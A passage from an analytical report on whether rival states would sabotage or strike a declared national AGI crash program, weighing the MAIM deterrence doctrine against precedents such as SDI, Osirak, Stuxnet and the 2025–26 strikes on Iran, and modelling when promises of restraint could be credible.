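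Either side could misread the other. In Arnold's example, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, conclude that it is racing ahead and set off an unnecessary round of sabotage. Even a small error rate adds up over a long standoff. If each government has a 2 percent chance of a serious false alarm in any month, and the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one within five years is about 91 percent (1 − 0.98¹²⁰). Most would presumably end in a protest or a minor cyberattack. But each would test whether the two sides could keep a dispute from escalating, and Rehman and colleagues warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

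Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are right that a frightened state might attack on bad information under any doctrine. But a government that had publicly promised to sabotage dangerous projects would be under more pressure to act on an ambiguous report than one that had made no such promise.

The clearest trigger MAIM's supporters have offered is the intelligence recursion. Abecassis objects that this leaves the decision until almost the last moment. The start of a recursion is also hard to identify, because AI already helps with AI research and will probably do a little more of it each year. A builder could move toward full automation in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence,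 leaving time to respond.

They also deny that deterrence needs an exact red line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. The threshold is unknown, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. This shows that vague threats can coexist with restraint, though rivals may have had too little to gain from attacking the grid. A state that expected to gain lasting supremacy by going slightly past an unclear line would have much more reason to try.

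Even Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" as a trigger for sabotage or military strikes because the term is too vague for anyone to know what to avoid, although a declared AGI crash program would make it the most obvious trigger.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to allow them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a rival can't credibly threaten to attack dangerous projects until it can recognize them, which requires inspections. He would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Foreign governments could monitor those fairly well and would have years to respond. But such a line would also stop a great deal of harmless and useful AI, which would make it much harder for any government to accept.

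### The risk of escalation

The most serious objection to strikes is that the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. The 2018 US nuclear policy review said that Washington might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Wildeford and Delaney think a missile strike on a data center would probably be even more dangerous. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. If Washington expected that, it would ignore their threats.

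Delaney warns that an attack on AI infrastructure might also look more aggressive than the attacker intended, because the economy and the armed forces depend on the same machines. The Gulf outages fit this concern, since an attack on one American company interrupted other people's banking. A remote site that only trained one model would be a safer target in this sense, which is why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centers away from cities.

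The escalation ladder is meant to let both governments back down before they reach missile strikes. It would work best if each knew how the other ranked different attacks, but they have not discussed this publicly. Washington might also treat early warnings as a bluff. Delaney recalls that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through.

He estimates a probability of about 70 percent that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States built superintelligence alone. If China did expect this, he sees a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If that happened, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months.

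The multiplication is correct, but his description of the result is too narrow. The second step includes a delay of six months, so his figures imply a 42 percent chance of that much delay (0.7 × 0.6). The 25 percent is the chance that this delay happens and the United States then gives way. The remaining 17 percent covers cases in which China has done serious damage to American AI and Washington refuses to stop. Those are probably the most dangerous cases, and the 25 percent figure leaves them out. The inputs are one researcher's judgment, and a reader who shares Fearon's doubts about AGI and nuclear deterrence would start with a much lower number.

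### The dilemma of protecting the program

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that protecting a program against theft and sabotage could leave a government no safer. If security is weak, rivals can steal the research and keep pace, so the program subsidizes theirs. Strong security would remove the access that made waiting tolerable for rivals, and they may attack instead. The strictest measures, such as disconnecting machines from outside networks and closely monitoring staff, would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, where one attack could destroy more of it.

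Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then there would be no race to win. The government might hide its progress, which Katzke and Futerman consider unlikely. Or rivals might believe they could win the race themselves. That would require the two sides to stay close, which would leave the leader no spare time to make its system safe. Yet many supporters of a national program want a lead precisely to have that time.

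The dilemma is probably less strict than it sounds, because security is a matter of degree. A rival might steal a model's design but not the model itself, or learn how far the program had got without learning how it worked. The transition could be the most dangerous time. The Harris brothers' plan would secure American research before speeding it up, so China would lose its sources just as the program was about to accelerate, and would have to decide what to do using old information.

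Some supporters of MAIM would accept weaker security. Delaney's list of policies for people who want MAIM to succeed includes stopping short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what a project is doing and disrupt it without missiles. A president would probably struggle to defend this policy before Congress, because the security gaps that let Chinese intelligence watch the program could also let China, or a less careful government, steal the model.

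Mazarr, like Frelinger and Mueller, would make the AI industry resilient enough that nobody could expect to gain by attacking it. He suggests dispersing and concealing parts of it, defending them actively and keeping spare capacity. He doesn't think these measures would frighten a rival into war, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so there would be no single moment when one state could dominate.

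If Mazarr is right, a well-protected American program would be safer and give China little cause for panic. But if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that recursive AI self-improvement could turn a small lead into dominance, that protection would leave rivals no option except giving in or going to war. They suggest that Russia might then prefer preventive war. The disagreement is mostly about the speed of AI progress and has little to do with the builder's intentions.

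A government could make its data centers hard to destroy and still let outsiders check where the chips were and what kind of work they were doing. Hendrycks and Khoja describe early research on such checks as promising. Such checks would relieve a rival's fear of a hidden breakthrough, but the rival would still fear a visible one that it could no longer stop.

Governments may start protecting their data centers long before anyone settles this argument. After the Iranian strikes, the UAE began considering underground data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that the largest AI sites could easily be put underground, because such sites are so big and give off so much heat.

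## How states reacted to earlier programs that alarmed them

No state has yet declared an AGI crash program, but governments have reacted to other foreign projects that they feared would leave them exposed. In 1983 the United States announced a missile shield, which it described as defensive and later offered to share, and Soviet documents now show how Moscow responded. Nuclear programs provide the best evidence on preventive action because governments have repeatedly considered attacking them and have sometimes done so.

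### Reagan's missile shield

On March 23, 1983, Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), studied lasers, interceptors and other weapons, many of them to be based in orbit, that might destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Reagan said that the United States wanted neither military superiority nor political advantage, but he admitted that defenses paired with offensive weapons could be "viewed as fostering an aggressive policy".

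Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, took that view four days later. He told the newspaper Pravda that the plan might appeal to laymen because it sounded defensive. But the United States was also improving its offensive missiles, and he called the combination "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union". He feared that even a weak shield would weaken Soviet retaliation after an American first strike.

American analysts reasoned the same way about Soviet defenses. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, quotes a US intelligence estimate from the period which judged that Moscow would not trust its missile defenses against a full-scale attack but would value them against weakened retaliation. Andropov's interpretation was therefore standard, and other American actions made it more convincing. Two weeks before the speech, Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", and the United States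 was about to deploy missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet targets at very short notice. Podvig writes that Moscow saw all these steps as a coordinated attempt to change the strategic balance. China would probably read an American AGI declaration the same way, together with chip restrictions and Washington's other actions at the time.

Reagan responded to Soviet fears by offering to share the technology. He raised the idea within days of his speech and repeated it to Gorbachev at the Reykjavik summit in October 1986. Gorbachev replied that he could not take the offer seriously, because the Americans would not even share oil equipment or milking machines. He said that sharing SDI would be a second American revolution. Reagan was probably sincere, but the system did not exist, and a future president would have had to keep the promise. Meanwhile, Gorbachev could see what the United States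 was refusing to sell him that year. China would have the same reason to doubt a promise to share AGI as long as the United States restricted chip sales.

At Reykjavik, the Soviet Union offered large cuts in offensive weapons, but only if the United States confined SDI tests to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, and Gorbachev withdrew the offer. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, later studied memoirs and Soviet documents to find out what had gone wrong. The Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye* describes what he found as a history of deception, missed opportunities and misunderstandings.

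### What Moscow did about it

Most histories of SDI rely almost entirely on American sources, according to Physics Today's *The Strategic Offense Initiative*. Podvig instead used the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser to the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry. These papers show much less urgency in 1983 than Andropov's words suggest. The commission that oversaw military production planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of that year, none of them related to Reagan's announcement. Soviet officials did not yet understand how large the program would be, and Washington did not formally establish it until 1984. Moscow accused the United States of seeking a first-strike advantage before seriously studying the technology.

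Soviet scientists who studied the US Strategic Defense Initiative were skeptical. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers had already tried to build lasers that could destroy warheads and had given up in 1978.

The Soviet Union started a similar effort despite the skeptics. On July 15, 1985, its leaders approved two large research programs, one on ground-based missile defense and one on space weapons. The aim was to have the necessary technology by 1995 in case they decided to deploy their own shield. Most of the projects were older than SDI, and the package included the Mir space station and ordinary communications satellites. Podvig thinks the defense industry probably grouped these projects with the response to SDI to make their funding more reliable. He also finds that political and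 military leaders' worries about destabilizing the nuclear balance had essentially no effect on the industry's plans.

An American AGI program could help Chinese chipmakers and AI companies in the same way. They could demand more money to match it, even if Chinese leaders doubted it would work. American analysts might then mistake their lobbying for a national decision to race.

Soviet industry rushed to build the Skif-DM spacecraft as a step toward a laser that could attack satellites. By February 1987 Soviet leaders had become more interested in arms control, and a state commission canceled the experiments that looked like weapons tests. The Politburo approved the launch at the last moment, and a software error then kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit. Podvig thinks the failure probably saved Moscow from a major diplomatic setback.

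Two days after the Reykjavik summit, the Politburo asked for ways to defeat SDI, the planned American missile shield, without building a Soviet one. By July 1987 the defense industry had detailed plans for decoys, maneuvering warheads, and missiles that had shorter engine burns or rotated so that a laser could not keep heating one spot. Engineers also studied a large missile with eight separate second stages, so that a defense trying to destroy it early in its flight would have to hit eight targets instead of one. Most of these measures used proven technology and were fairly cheap. Podvig argues that they gave Soviet leaders the confidence to stop insisting on limits to SDI, and in December 1987 they signed a treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles. They never carried out most of the plans, which were meant for use if arms control failed.

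Some American writers credit SDI with winning the Cold War by threatening the Soviet Union with a race it could not afford. Supporters of an AGI program could hope for the same result. Podvig finds no evidence that SDI added much to Soviet military spending and concludes that it made arms control harder. His evidence is limited because one official's papers show more about budgets and plans than about leaders' private fears. Soviet participants usually insisted that they had recognized SDI's weaknesses early, but they also admitted that it had caused serious concern.

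The Soviet response to SDI fits well with Fearon's expectation that a threatened nuclear power would respond with countermeasures. Soviet leaders believed the worst about American intentions, but they had a secure second strike and did not attack SDI's laboratories. It took them more than four years after Andropov's accusation to develop a countermeasures plan they trusted. By then they knew a great deal about SDI's likely capabilities, partly because Soviet scientists had discussed the physics with American colleagues. A closed AGI program would give a rival less information and perhaps much less time to respond.

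### Washington and China's first bomb

The Kennedy administration was deeply worried about China's nuclear program. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, said it and Cuba were the two issues foremost in the president's mind. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct the debate about stopping the Chinese program. Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing and covert paramilitary raids, according to the National Security Archive (2001), and his aides discussed preventive action with senior officials from Taiwan.

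In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese nuclear program or accept American action against it. Historians disagree about whether Kennedy had a military strike in mind. Khrushchev showed no interest, although his relations with China were already bad.

A State Department study argued that the danger was much smaller than Kennedy feared. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes the study's judgment that a Chinese nuclear capability "need impose no new military restrictions" on American responses to aggression in Asia. The study predicted that the United States would remain far stronger even if China built intercontinental missiles, and that China would go on probing its neighbors' borders and supporting revolutionaries. It recommended no change in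 policy. Secretary of State Dean Rusk received it favorably.

On September 15, 1964, seven weeks before a presidential election, Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack on China's nuclear sites. They preferred to let China test a bomb, though they were willing to reconsider if the United States and China went to war for some other reason. Intelligence analysts had just predicted that China would probably not have enough material for a test before the end of the year, but China exploded its first bomb on October 16. The analysts had expected a plutonium bomb. China used uranium instead, so even a successful attack on the sites they considered most important might not have prevented the test.

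Washington did not attack, even though it had overwhelming nuclear superiority and the target could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Officials had concluded that the new weapon would do less harm than they first thought, which is the fourth link in the argument about an AGI program. Americans knew what an atomic bomb could do, but a government deciding whether to attack an AGI program would have much less evidence, and its analysts could be just as wrong about timing.

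The Soviet Union faced a harder version of the decision in 1969, when China already had a few nuclear weapons. After deadly border clashes that March, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow attacked China's nuclear facilities. Other hints followed, and Chinese leaders took them seriously enough to leave Beijing. It is still unclear whether Moscow intended to attack or only wanted to frighten China into border talks, which began in October. Moscow did not attack, even though China's arsenal was tiny compared with its own.

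### Israel's attack on Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in the best-known preventive strike on a nuclear program. Iraq had bought the reactor from France, declared it civilian and let international inspectors visit. The Israeli government believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs.

The attack on Osirak destroyed its target, but Iraq's response may have increased the long-term danger. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* uses Iraqi sources to show that the raid triggered a new covert weapons program and forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. The program was very inefficient, yet a decade later Iraq was nearly able to build a bomb. The Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* reports that Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the nuclear site.

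Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi reactor caused much delay, because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. *The Begin Doctrine*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, defends Israel's policy of attacking such reactors. It argues that the attacks in Iraq and Syria delayed the two countries' nuclear programs much longer than the physical damage alone would have, because of later events. In Iraq, those events were the 1991 Gulf War and the intrusive inspections that followed, neither of which Israel could have counted on in 1981.

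Syria is the stronger case for INSS. Israel destroyed a secret reactor there in 2007, and Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt it. North Korea had helped build it, and Syria probably could not have replaced it alone. A country that can't replace what it loses is easier to stop than one with its own scientists and industry. An American AGI program would have plenty of both, though it would depend on Taiwan for most of its advanced chips.

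The Osirak attack suggests that a strike can reduce the danger at first but increase it later, if it leads the target to pursue a weapon it was not yet seriously trying to build. A state that already had a crash program could not be provoked into starting one, but an attack could still lead it to hide the work, relax safety rules or spend even more.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was the best-known attempt to disrupt a nuclear program without bombing it. Security researchers discovered the malicious software in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially admitted responsibility. It targeted the industrial controllers that ran centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, changed the centrifuges' speed and hid the changes from the operators. Iran removed about 1,000 damaged centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010.

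New York Times reporter David Sanger found that Obama administration officials believed the sabotage operation had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Some outside experts thought the delay was much shorter, because Iran replaced the machines within months and kept enriching uranium. Sanger also reported that Washington wanted the operation partly to persuade Israel that it did not need to bomb Iran. By his account, the sabotage reduced the immediate risk of war even if it did little lasting damage to the program.

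Stuxnet was built to damage only equipment like that at Natanz, but it also infected about 100,000 computers around the world, presumably far more than its designers wanted. American officials later blamed Iran for cyberattacks on US banks, which may have been partly retaliation. Neither side went to war over the operation, which supports the view that governments can tolerate covert sabotage, at least when the damage is limited and nobody admits responsibility.

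The sabotage of Iran's centrifuges at Natanz depended on engineers not knowing why the machines were failing. For the reasons Abecassis gives, a similar attack on AI training would probably cause a shorter delay. It might do more harm to the power and cooling equipment, which, like the centrifuges, depends on industrial controllers.

### The attacks on Iran since June 2025

Fifteen years after Stuxnet was discovered, Israel and the United States attacked the same program openly. Israel began on June 13, 2025, with strikes that hit Natanz and killed more than a dozen of Iran's leading nuclear scientists. On June 21 the United States bombed Natanz, the deeply buried enrichment plant at Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) notes that Iran had declared all three sites and that they were under international safeguards. Neither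 attacker presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a bomb, and the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Rafael Grossi, said he had no proof of a systematic effort to build one.

The first damage assessments differed widely, and the governments that had ordered the attacks tended to make the most favorable ones. Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" the program, and Israel's atomic energy commission estimated a delay of "many years". The Pentagon estimated one to two years, but the US Defense Intelligence Agency had at first estimated a few months, according to an official who spoke to CNN. Grossi thought that Iran could resume enrichment within months.

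US intelligence later settled on a figure in between. Before June 2025, it thought Iran could build a bomb within about three to six months of deciding to. Afterward the estimate was about nine months to a year, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). The strikes therefore added about six months. The estimate was unchanged in May 2026, after two months of a second, much larger war, though American forces had concentrated on other targets.

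These estimates measure how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, not how much the strikes delayed one. The strikes delayed nothing if Iran was not going to build a bomb, and they may have made one more likely if they convinced its leaders that only a bomb could protect them. By June 2026 Western officials thought the risk of a covert weapons effort was higher than before the first strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *Threat Of Iran Pursuing Nuclear Weapons Higher Now Than Before War*.

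The attacks did much more damage to buildings than to Iran's nuclear material. They destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. But the IAEA cannot account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. American experts think much of it is in tunnels too deep for American bombs to reach. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) reports that experts were still warning in August that Iran might have enough for up to ten bombs.

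Copies of a trained AI model would be even harder to destroy than a stockpile of uranium, but neither would be immediately useful. Iran would have to enrich its uranium further and turn it into metal, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that it could not make a bomb after losing the plant that did this conversion. A saved model would be of little use without chips. An attacker could therefore hope to delay the next step even if it could not destroy the uranium or the model.

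The killing of Iranian scientists may have done damage that satellite images cannot show. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, thinks it made Iran less certain that it could build a working bomb. He said that knowledge "can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". An AI program would be similarly vulnerable if only a few people knew how to run its largest training jobs, though it would become less vulnerable as AI took over more of the research.

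### How the attacks made Iran harder to watch

Iran's parliament passed a law against cooperating with the IAEA within days of the first strikes. By November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). In the previous quarter they had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany complained that for a year and a half the agency had "lost continuity of knowledge" about Iran's most highly enriched uranium.

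On June 12, 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing began that morning and the inspection did not take place. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

The attackers therefore know less about some parts of the program than they did before they bombed it. This is a serious problem for MAIM, which works only if rivals can see what a project is doing after the first sabotage as well as before it. A government that had just lost a data center would have good reason to expel foreign monitors and hide its next data center. Its rival would then have worse information when deciding whether to attack again.

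Each further attack may also have to be more powerful. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* reported that satellite images showed repairs at Parchin, a military site, and at Pickaxe Mountain, an underground site near Natanz, but no repairs at the three sites that the United States had bombed. In September 2026, Al-Monitor's *Iran's Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump's military options* reported that the Pentagon had hurried to test weapons that might penetrate deeper than those it dropped in 2025. If the largest AI sites are too hard to bury, an attacker might keep its advantage over them for longer than over nuclear sites.

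Iran's retaliation also became more harmful to its attackers. In June 2025 Iran fired missiles at Israel for 12 days, but it warned Washington before attacking an American base in Qatar. During the 2026 war it choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about 20 percent of the world's oil supplies. By November the United States and Iran were negotiating again, Salem (2026) reported in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*. Iran was much weaker than its attackers and had no nuclear weapons. China and the United States could do far more damage to each other.

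### Which nuclear programs states attack

Famous cases can mislead, because people remember bombed reactors better than attacks that governments decided against. Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps therefore collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities, which is a small number for a period in which many countries had nuclear programs and enemies.

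*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) found that the main predictors of a state attacking, or considering attacking, another's nuclear program were past fighting between the two countries, a highly autocratic government in the target country and divergent foreign policies. The effect of past fighting was statistically significant at the 1 percent level, and other researchers obtained the same result in 2020 from the original data and code, according to FORRT's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. Their reanalysis confirms the calculation, but not the judgments about which cases to include.

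Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation deterred attacks. Potential attackers responded more to whether they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. This supports the view that a rival's beliefs about a program's purpose affect whether it attacks, even if Fearon's model does not require those beliefs.

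Applied to AGI, the predictors suggest that an American attack on China is more likely than a Chinese attack on the United States. The two countries fought in Korea and have divergent interests, but only China has a highly autocratic government. Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies supports the same conclusion if the United States builds AGI first.

A more basic limitation is that the dataset covers only attacks on states without nuclear weapons, so its finding about retaliation mostly concerns conventional retaliation. A state willing to risk missile attacks on its cities might not risk a nuclear attack. Some of the attacks also took place during existing wars. Iran bombed Osirak in September 1980, during its war with Iraq and nine months before Israel did, and Iraq later bombed Iran's unfinished reactor at Bushehr. Those attacks, like Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centers,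 are better evidence of what states do during a war than of what would make them start one.

### How close the cases come to an AGI program

The table compares the cases. Its delay column shows only the effect of the rival's actions on the program.

| Case | Was the program declared? | Was its owner nuclear-armed? | What the rival believed | What the rival did | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDI, 1983–87 | Yes, as defensive | Yes | A shield would weaken retaliation after an American first strike | Protested, funded similar research, then planned cheap countermeasures | None |
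| China's bomb, 1961–64 | Partly | No | At first, that it was a grave threat; later, that it would change little | Considered attacks but made none | None |
| China's arsenal, 1969 | Yes | Yes, with a few weapons | A hostile neighbor was becoming more dangerous | Hinted at an attack, then negotiated | None |
| Osirak, 1981 | Yes, as civilian | No | Iraq would make plutonium for bombs | Bombed the reactor | Disputed, and followed by a covert program |
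| Stuxnet, to 2010 | Yes, as civilian | No | Iran was moving toward a bomb | Secretly damaged centrifuges | Estimates run from very little to two years |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Yes, as civilian | No | Iran could not be allowed to get close to a bomb | Bombed sites and killed scientists | About six months, by US intelligence estimates |

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) is the closest precedent for the declaration of a national AGI crash program. A nuclear-armed state announced an ambitious program and called it defensive, but could not convince its rival. The technologies are less alike. SDI would have needed years of visible tests and launches before it could threaten anyone, and Soviet physicists could estimate what a laser might do. A rival could not make a similar estimate for a finished AGI.

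Washington had to judge China's first bomb before seeing its political effects, and a rival would have to judge AGI the same way. But China was catching up with a technology the United States already had, while the first state to build AGI would have something its rival lacked. This is one reason the State Department's reassuring argument might not persuade Beijing.

The Osirak reactor resembles a crash program that keeps its best chips in one place, since a single raid could destroy years of work. Iran's program is a better comparison for a crash program in a large country with many sites and skilled people. Stuxnet is closest to the sabotage that MAIM's supporters expect, and suggests that a rival could get away with such an operation. But none of these targets could respond with nuclear weapons. China, in 1969, was the only nuclear-armed state in the table that came close to suffering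 a preventive attack, and the Soviet Union held back.

The delays are also hard to compare with delays in AI. Iran's enrichment program was already decades old when the United States bombed it, so six months was a small setback. In an AGI race, the same delay could erase the entire American lead estimated by Wildeford and Delaney.

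## Promises of restraint and what could make them believable

A government that wanted to prevent an attack on its AGI program could promise not to use AGI to destroy or subjugate its rivals. Like Reagan's offer to share missile defense, this would be a promise about a technology that did not exist yet. Patell and Guest examine what could make such a promise believable. They use "restraint" to mean a strategy in which the United States would not threaten another state's survival even if it had AI that made this easy, and "trampling" to mean the opposite.

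Even a fully believable promise of this kind would remove only a rival's strongest motive for an attack. The rival would still have a weaker motive, the fear of harder bargaining described in Fearon's model of preventive war.

### A game with two kinds of government

Patell and Guest adapt earlier models by Fearon and Powell. State A is building AGI and state B is its rival. A is either restrained, in which case it gains nothing from trampling B, or aggressive, in which case it gains a lot. A knows which it is, but B does not. The game has three moves:

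1. A sends a signal, either by paying a cost now or by accepting one that it may have to pay later.
2. B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war. If it does, the game ends and each side loses c.
3. If B waits, A gets a decisive advantage and decides whether to trample B. If it does, an aggressive A gains V_D and B loses V_B, which is more than c. If it does not, both score zero, which stands for continued peace.

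The numbers in the following examples are invented. Each side loses 20 if they go to war. An aggressive A gains 60 by trampling B, and B loses 100 if A tramples it. B would therefore rather fight than be trampled, but it likes peace best.

The game is the hardest case for reassurance, because A is certain to gain the advantage unless B attacks, and an attack is certain to prevent that.

### Costs that reveal nothing

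Suppose A tries to prove its good intentions by making an enormous gift to an international health fund. The gift is a sunk cost, because A cannot recover it whatever it does later. If the gift would persuade B not to attack, a restrained A would give up to 20, the amount it would lose in a war. An aggressive A would give up to 80, because it would avoid losing 20 in a war and could go on to gain 60. An aggressive government would therefore make any gift that a restrained one would. B can work this out, so it learns nothing about A's intentions from the gift.

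A rival can usually learn more from an expensive act than it can when a decisive advantage is at stake. Mobilizing troops is expensive, so a state that cares little about a dispute may decide not to do it. But when a decisive advantage is at stake, the state with the worst intentions has the most to gain from winning its rival's trust, so it has the strongest incentive to spend money on doing so.

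Patell and Guest apply the same test to four kinds of cost, using a classification by the political scientist Quek.

| Kind of cost | Example | When the state pays | Would it make a promise of restraint believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | A large gift | Now, whatever it does later | No, an aggressive state would pay it too |
| Installment | Upkeep of a foreign military base | Later, whatever it does | No, for the same reason |
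| Tied hands | Damage to its reputation | Later, and only if it breaks its promise | Yes, if the damage is at least as large as the gain from dominance |
| Reducible | Property that a third party holds | Now, but it gets the property back if it keeps its promise | Yes, on the same condition |

### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty for breaking the promise can work where a gift cannot, because it changes what A wants to do once it has the advantage. If trampling B is worth 60 to an aggressive A and the penalty is 50, A breaks its promise and comes out 10 ahead. If the penalty is 60 or more, A gains nothing by breaking it. In general, the promise holds if V_D ≤ m, where V_D is the value of trampling B to an aggressive A and m is the penalty. Both kinds of government then agree to the penalty and keep the promise, so B can rely on it without knowing which kind it faces.

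A penalty could reveal A's type only in the unusual case where an aggressive A is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused that it would rather fight at once than accept the penalty. A might have this fear because B could soon build AGI too. In the example, the penalty would have to be at least 80, and A would have to weigh the fear at 20 or more.

Ordinary diplomatic penalties look far too small to hold the United States to a promise of restraint. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Other governments normally punish a broken promise by cooperating less in the future, but a state that dominated them all would hardly need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think the United States would still lose something by breaking its promise, since Americans might prefer leading a prosperous world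 to ruling a hostile one, but they doubt this would be enough to deter it.

The penalty can also come to matter less after both sides agree on it, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. Suppose the United States deposits $500 billion with a neutral country and will lose it if it tramples anyone. That is almost 2 percent of a $30 trillion economy. If AGI made the economy ten times larger, the same deposit would be less than 0.2 percent. The deposit could instead grow with the economy or consist of something AI cannot make more plentiful. Patell and Guest suggest prized historical artifacts.

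The penalty needed to make A's promise of restraint believable depends on how much power AGI would bring. If Fearon is right that nuclear forces would still protect B, trampling B's interests would do A great harm anyway, so a small penalty might be enough. But B would then need the promise less. B would most want the promise if its nuclear forces no longer protected it, but the promise would then be hardest to make believable because the penalty would have to be larger.

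### When intentions change

Patell and Guest also calculate how large a risk of changing intentions, their type shift problem, a rival can accept. Suppose B is convinced that A is restrained today but sees a probability p that A will have turned aggressive by the time it has AGI. If B waits, its expected loss is p × V_B. If it fights, it loses c. B therefore holds back only if:

p ≤ c / V_B

If a rival would lose 20 from a war and 100 from A's aggression, the limit is 20 percent. Even a small yearly risk that A turns aggressive can exceed this if the program takes long enough. At 5 percent a year, the total risk would be about 19 percent after four years and 23 percent after five. A rival might also suspect that power itself would change A's leaders, in which case the risk would be greatest just before the program succeeded.

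The limit is tighter if B has doubts about the present government. If B sees a 10 percent chance that A is already aggressive, it can tolerate only about an 11 percent chance that a restrained A will change (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.11 ≈ 0.2). But the formula assumes that nothing would stop the new leaders from breaking the promise. If the penalty for breaking it were larger than even they could gain, B would have no reason to attack, however likely a change of government was. A penalty that large would also protect B against deception by the present government.

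Covert sabotage is harder to prevent with promises, because a rival loses much less by it than by going to war. In the earlier example, sabotage removed 20 percent of the danger, and B lost 2 by carrying it out. With a possible loss of 100, B would do better by sabotaging the program whenever it put the chance of aggression above 10 percent (2 / (0.2 × 100)). A promise believable enough to prevent a war might therefore not stop B from sabotaging the data centers.

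### Why an uncertain rival is easier to reassure

Patell and Guest are more hopeful once they drop the assumption that A will certainly get a decisive advantage. If B sees only a 30 percent chance of that, it will attack only if it puts the chance that A is aggressive above about 67 percent (0.3 × 0.67 × 100 ≈ 20). If B sees a 20 percent chance of a decisive advantage, it would not start a war even if it were sure that A was aggressive. Small improvements in trust can then be enough to keep B from attacking.

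B might also expect any American lead to be temporary. A promise would then have to last only until B caught up, which makes it much easier to believe than one that has to last forever.

This need not contradict Kreps's view that uncertainty is the main danger. Uncertainty reassures only a rival that would otherwise be more pessimistic. Patell and Guest compare an uncertain rival with one that is sure the worst will happen, whereas Kreps worries that uncertain governments will imagine the worst.

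A declared crash program would remove some of this helpful doubt, so the government would have to offer B stronger reassurance than before, even if its intentions had not changed. If the announcement raised B's estimate of a decisive advantage from 30 to 60 percent, the highest chance of aggression that B could tolerate would fall from 67 to 33 percent.

### Public limits on use

A president could issue a public order ruling out the use of AI for a first strike, meaning any surprise attack, nuclear or not, designed to prevent serious retaliation. The order would show current policy and might give officials a reason to object if a later president wanted to abandon it, but that president could still replace the order.

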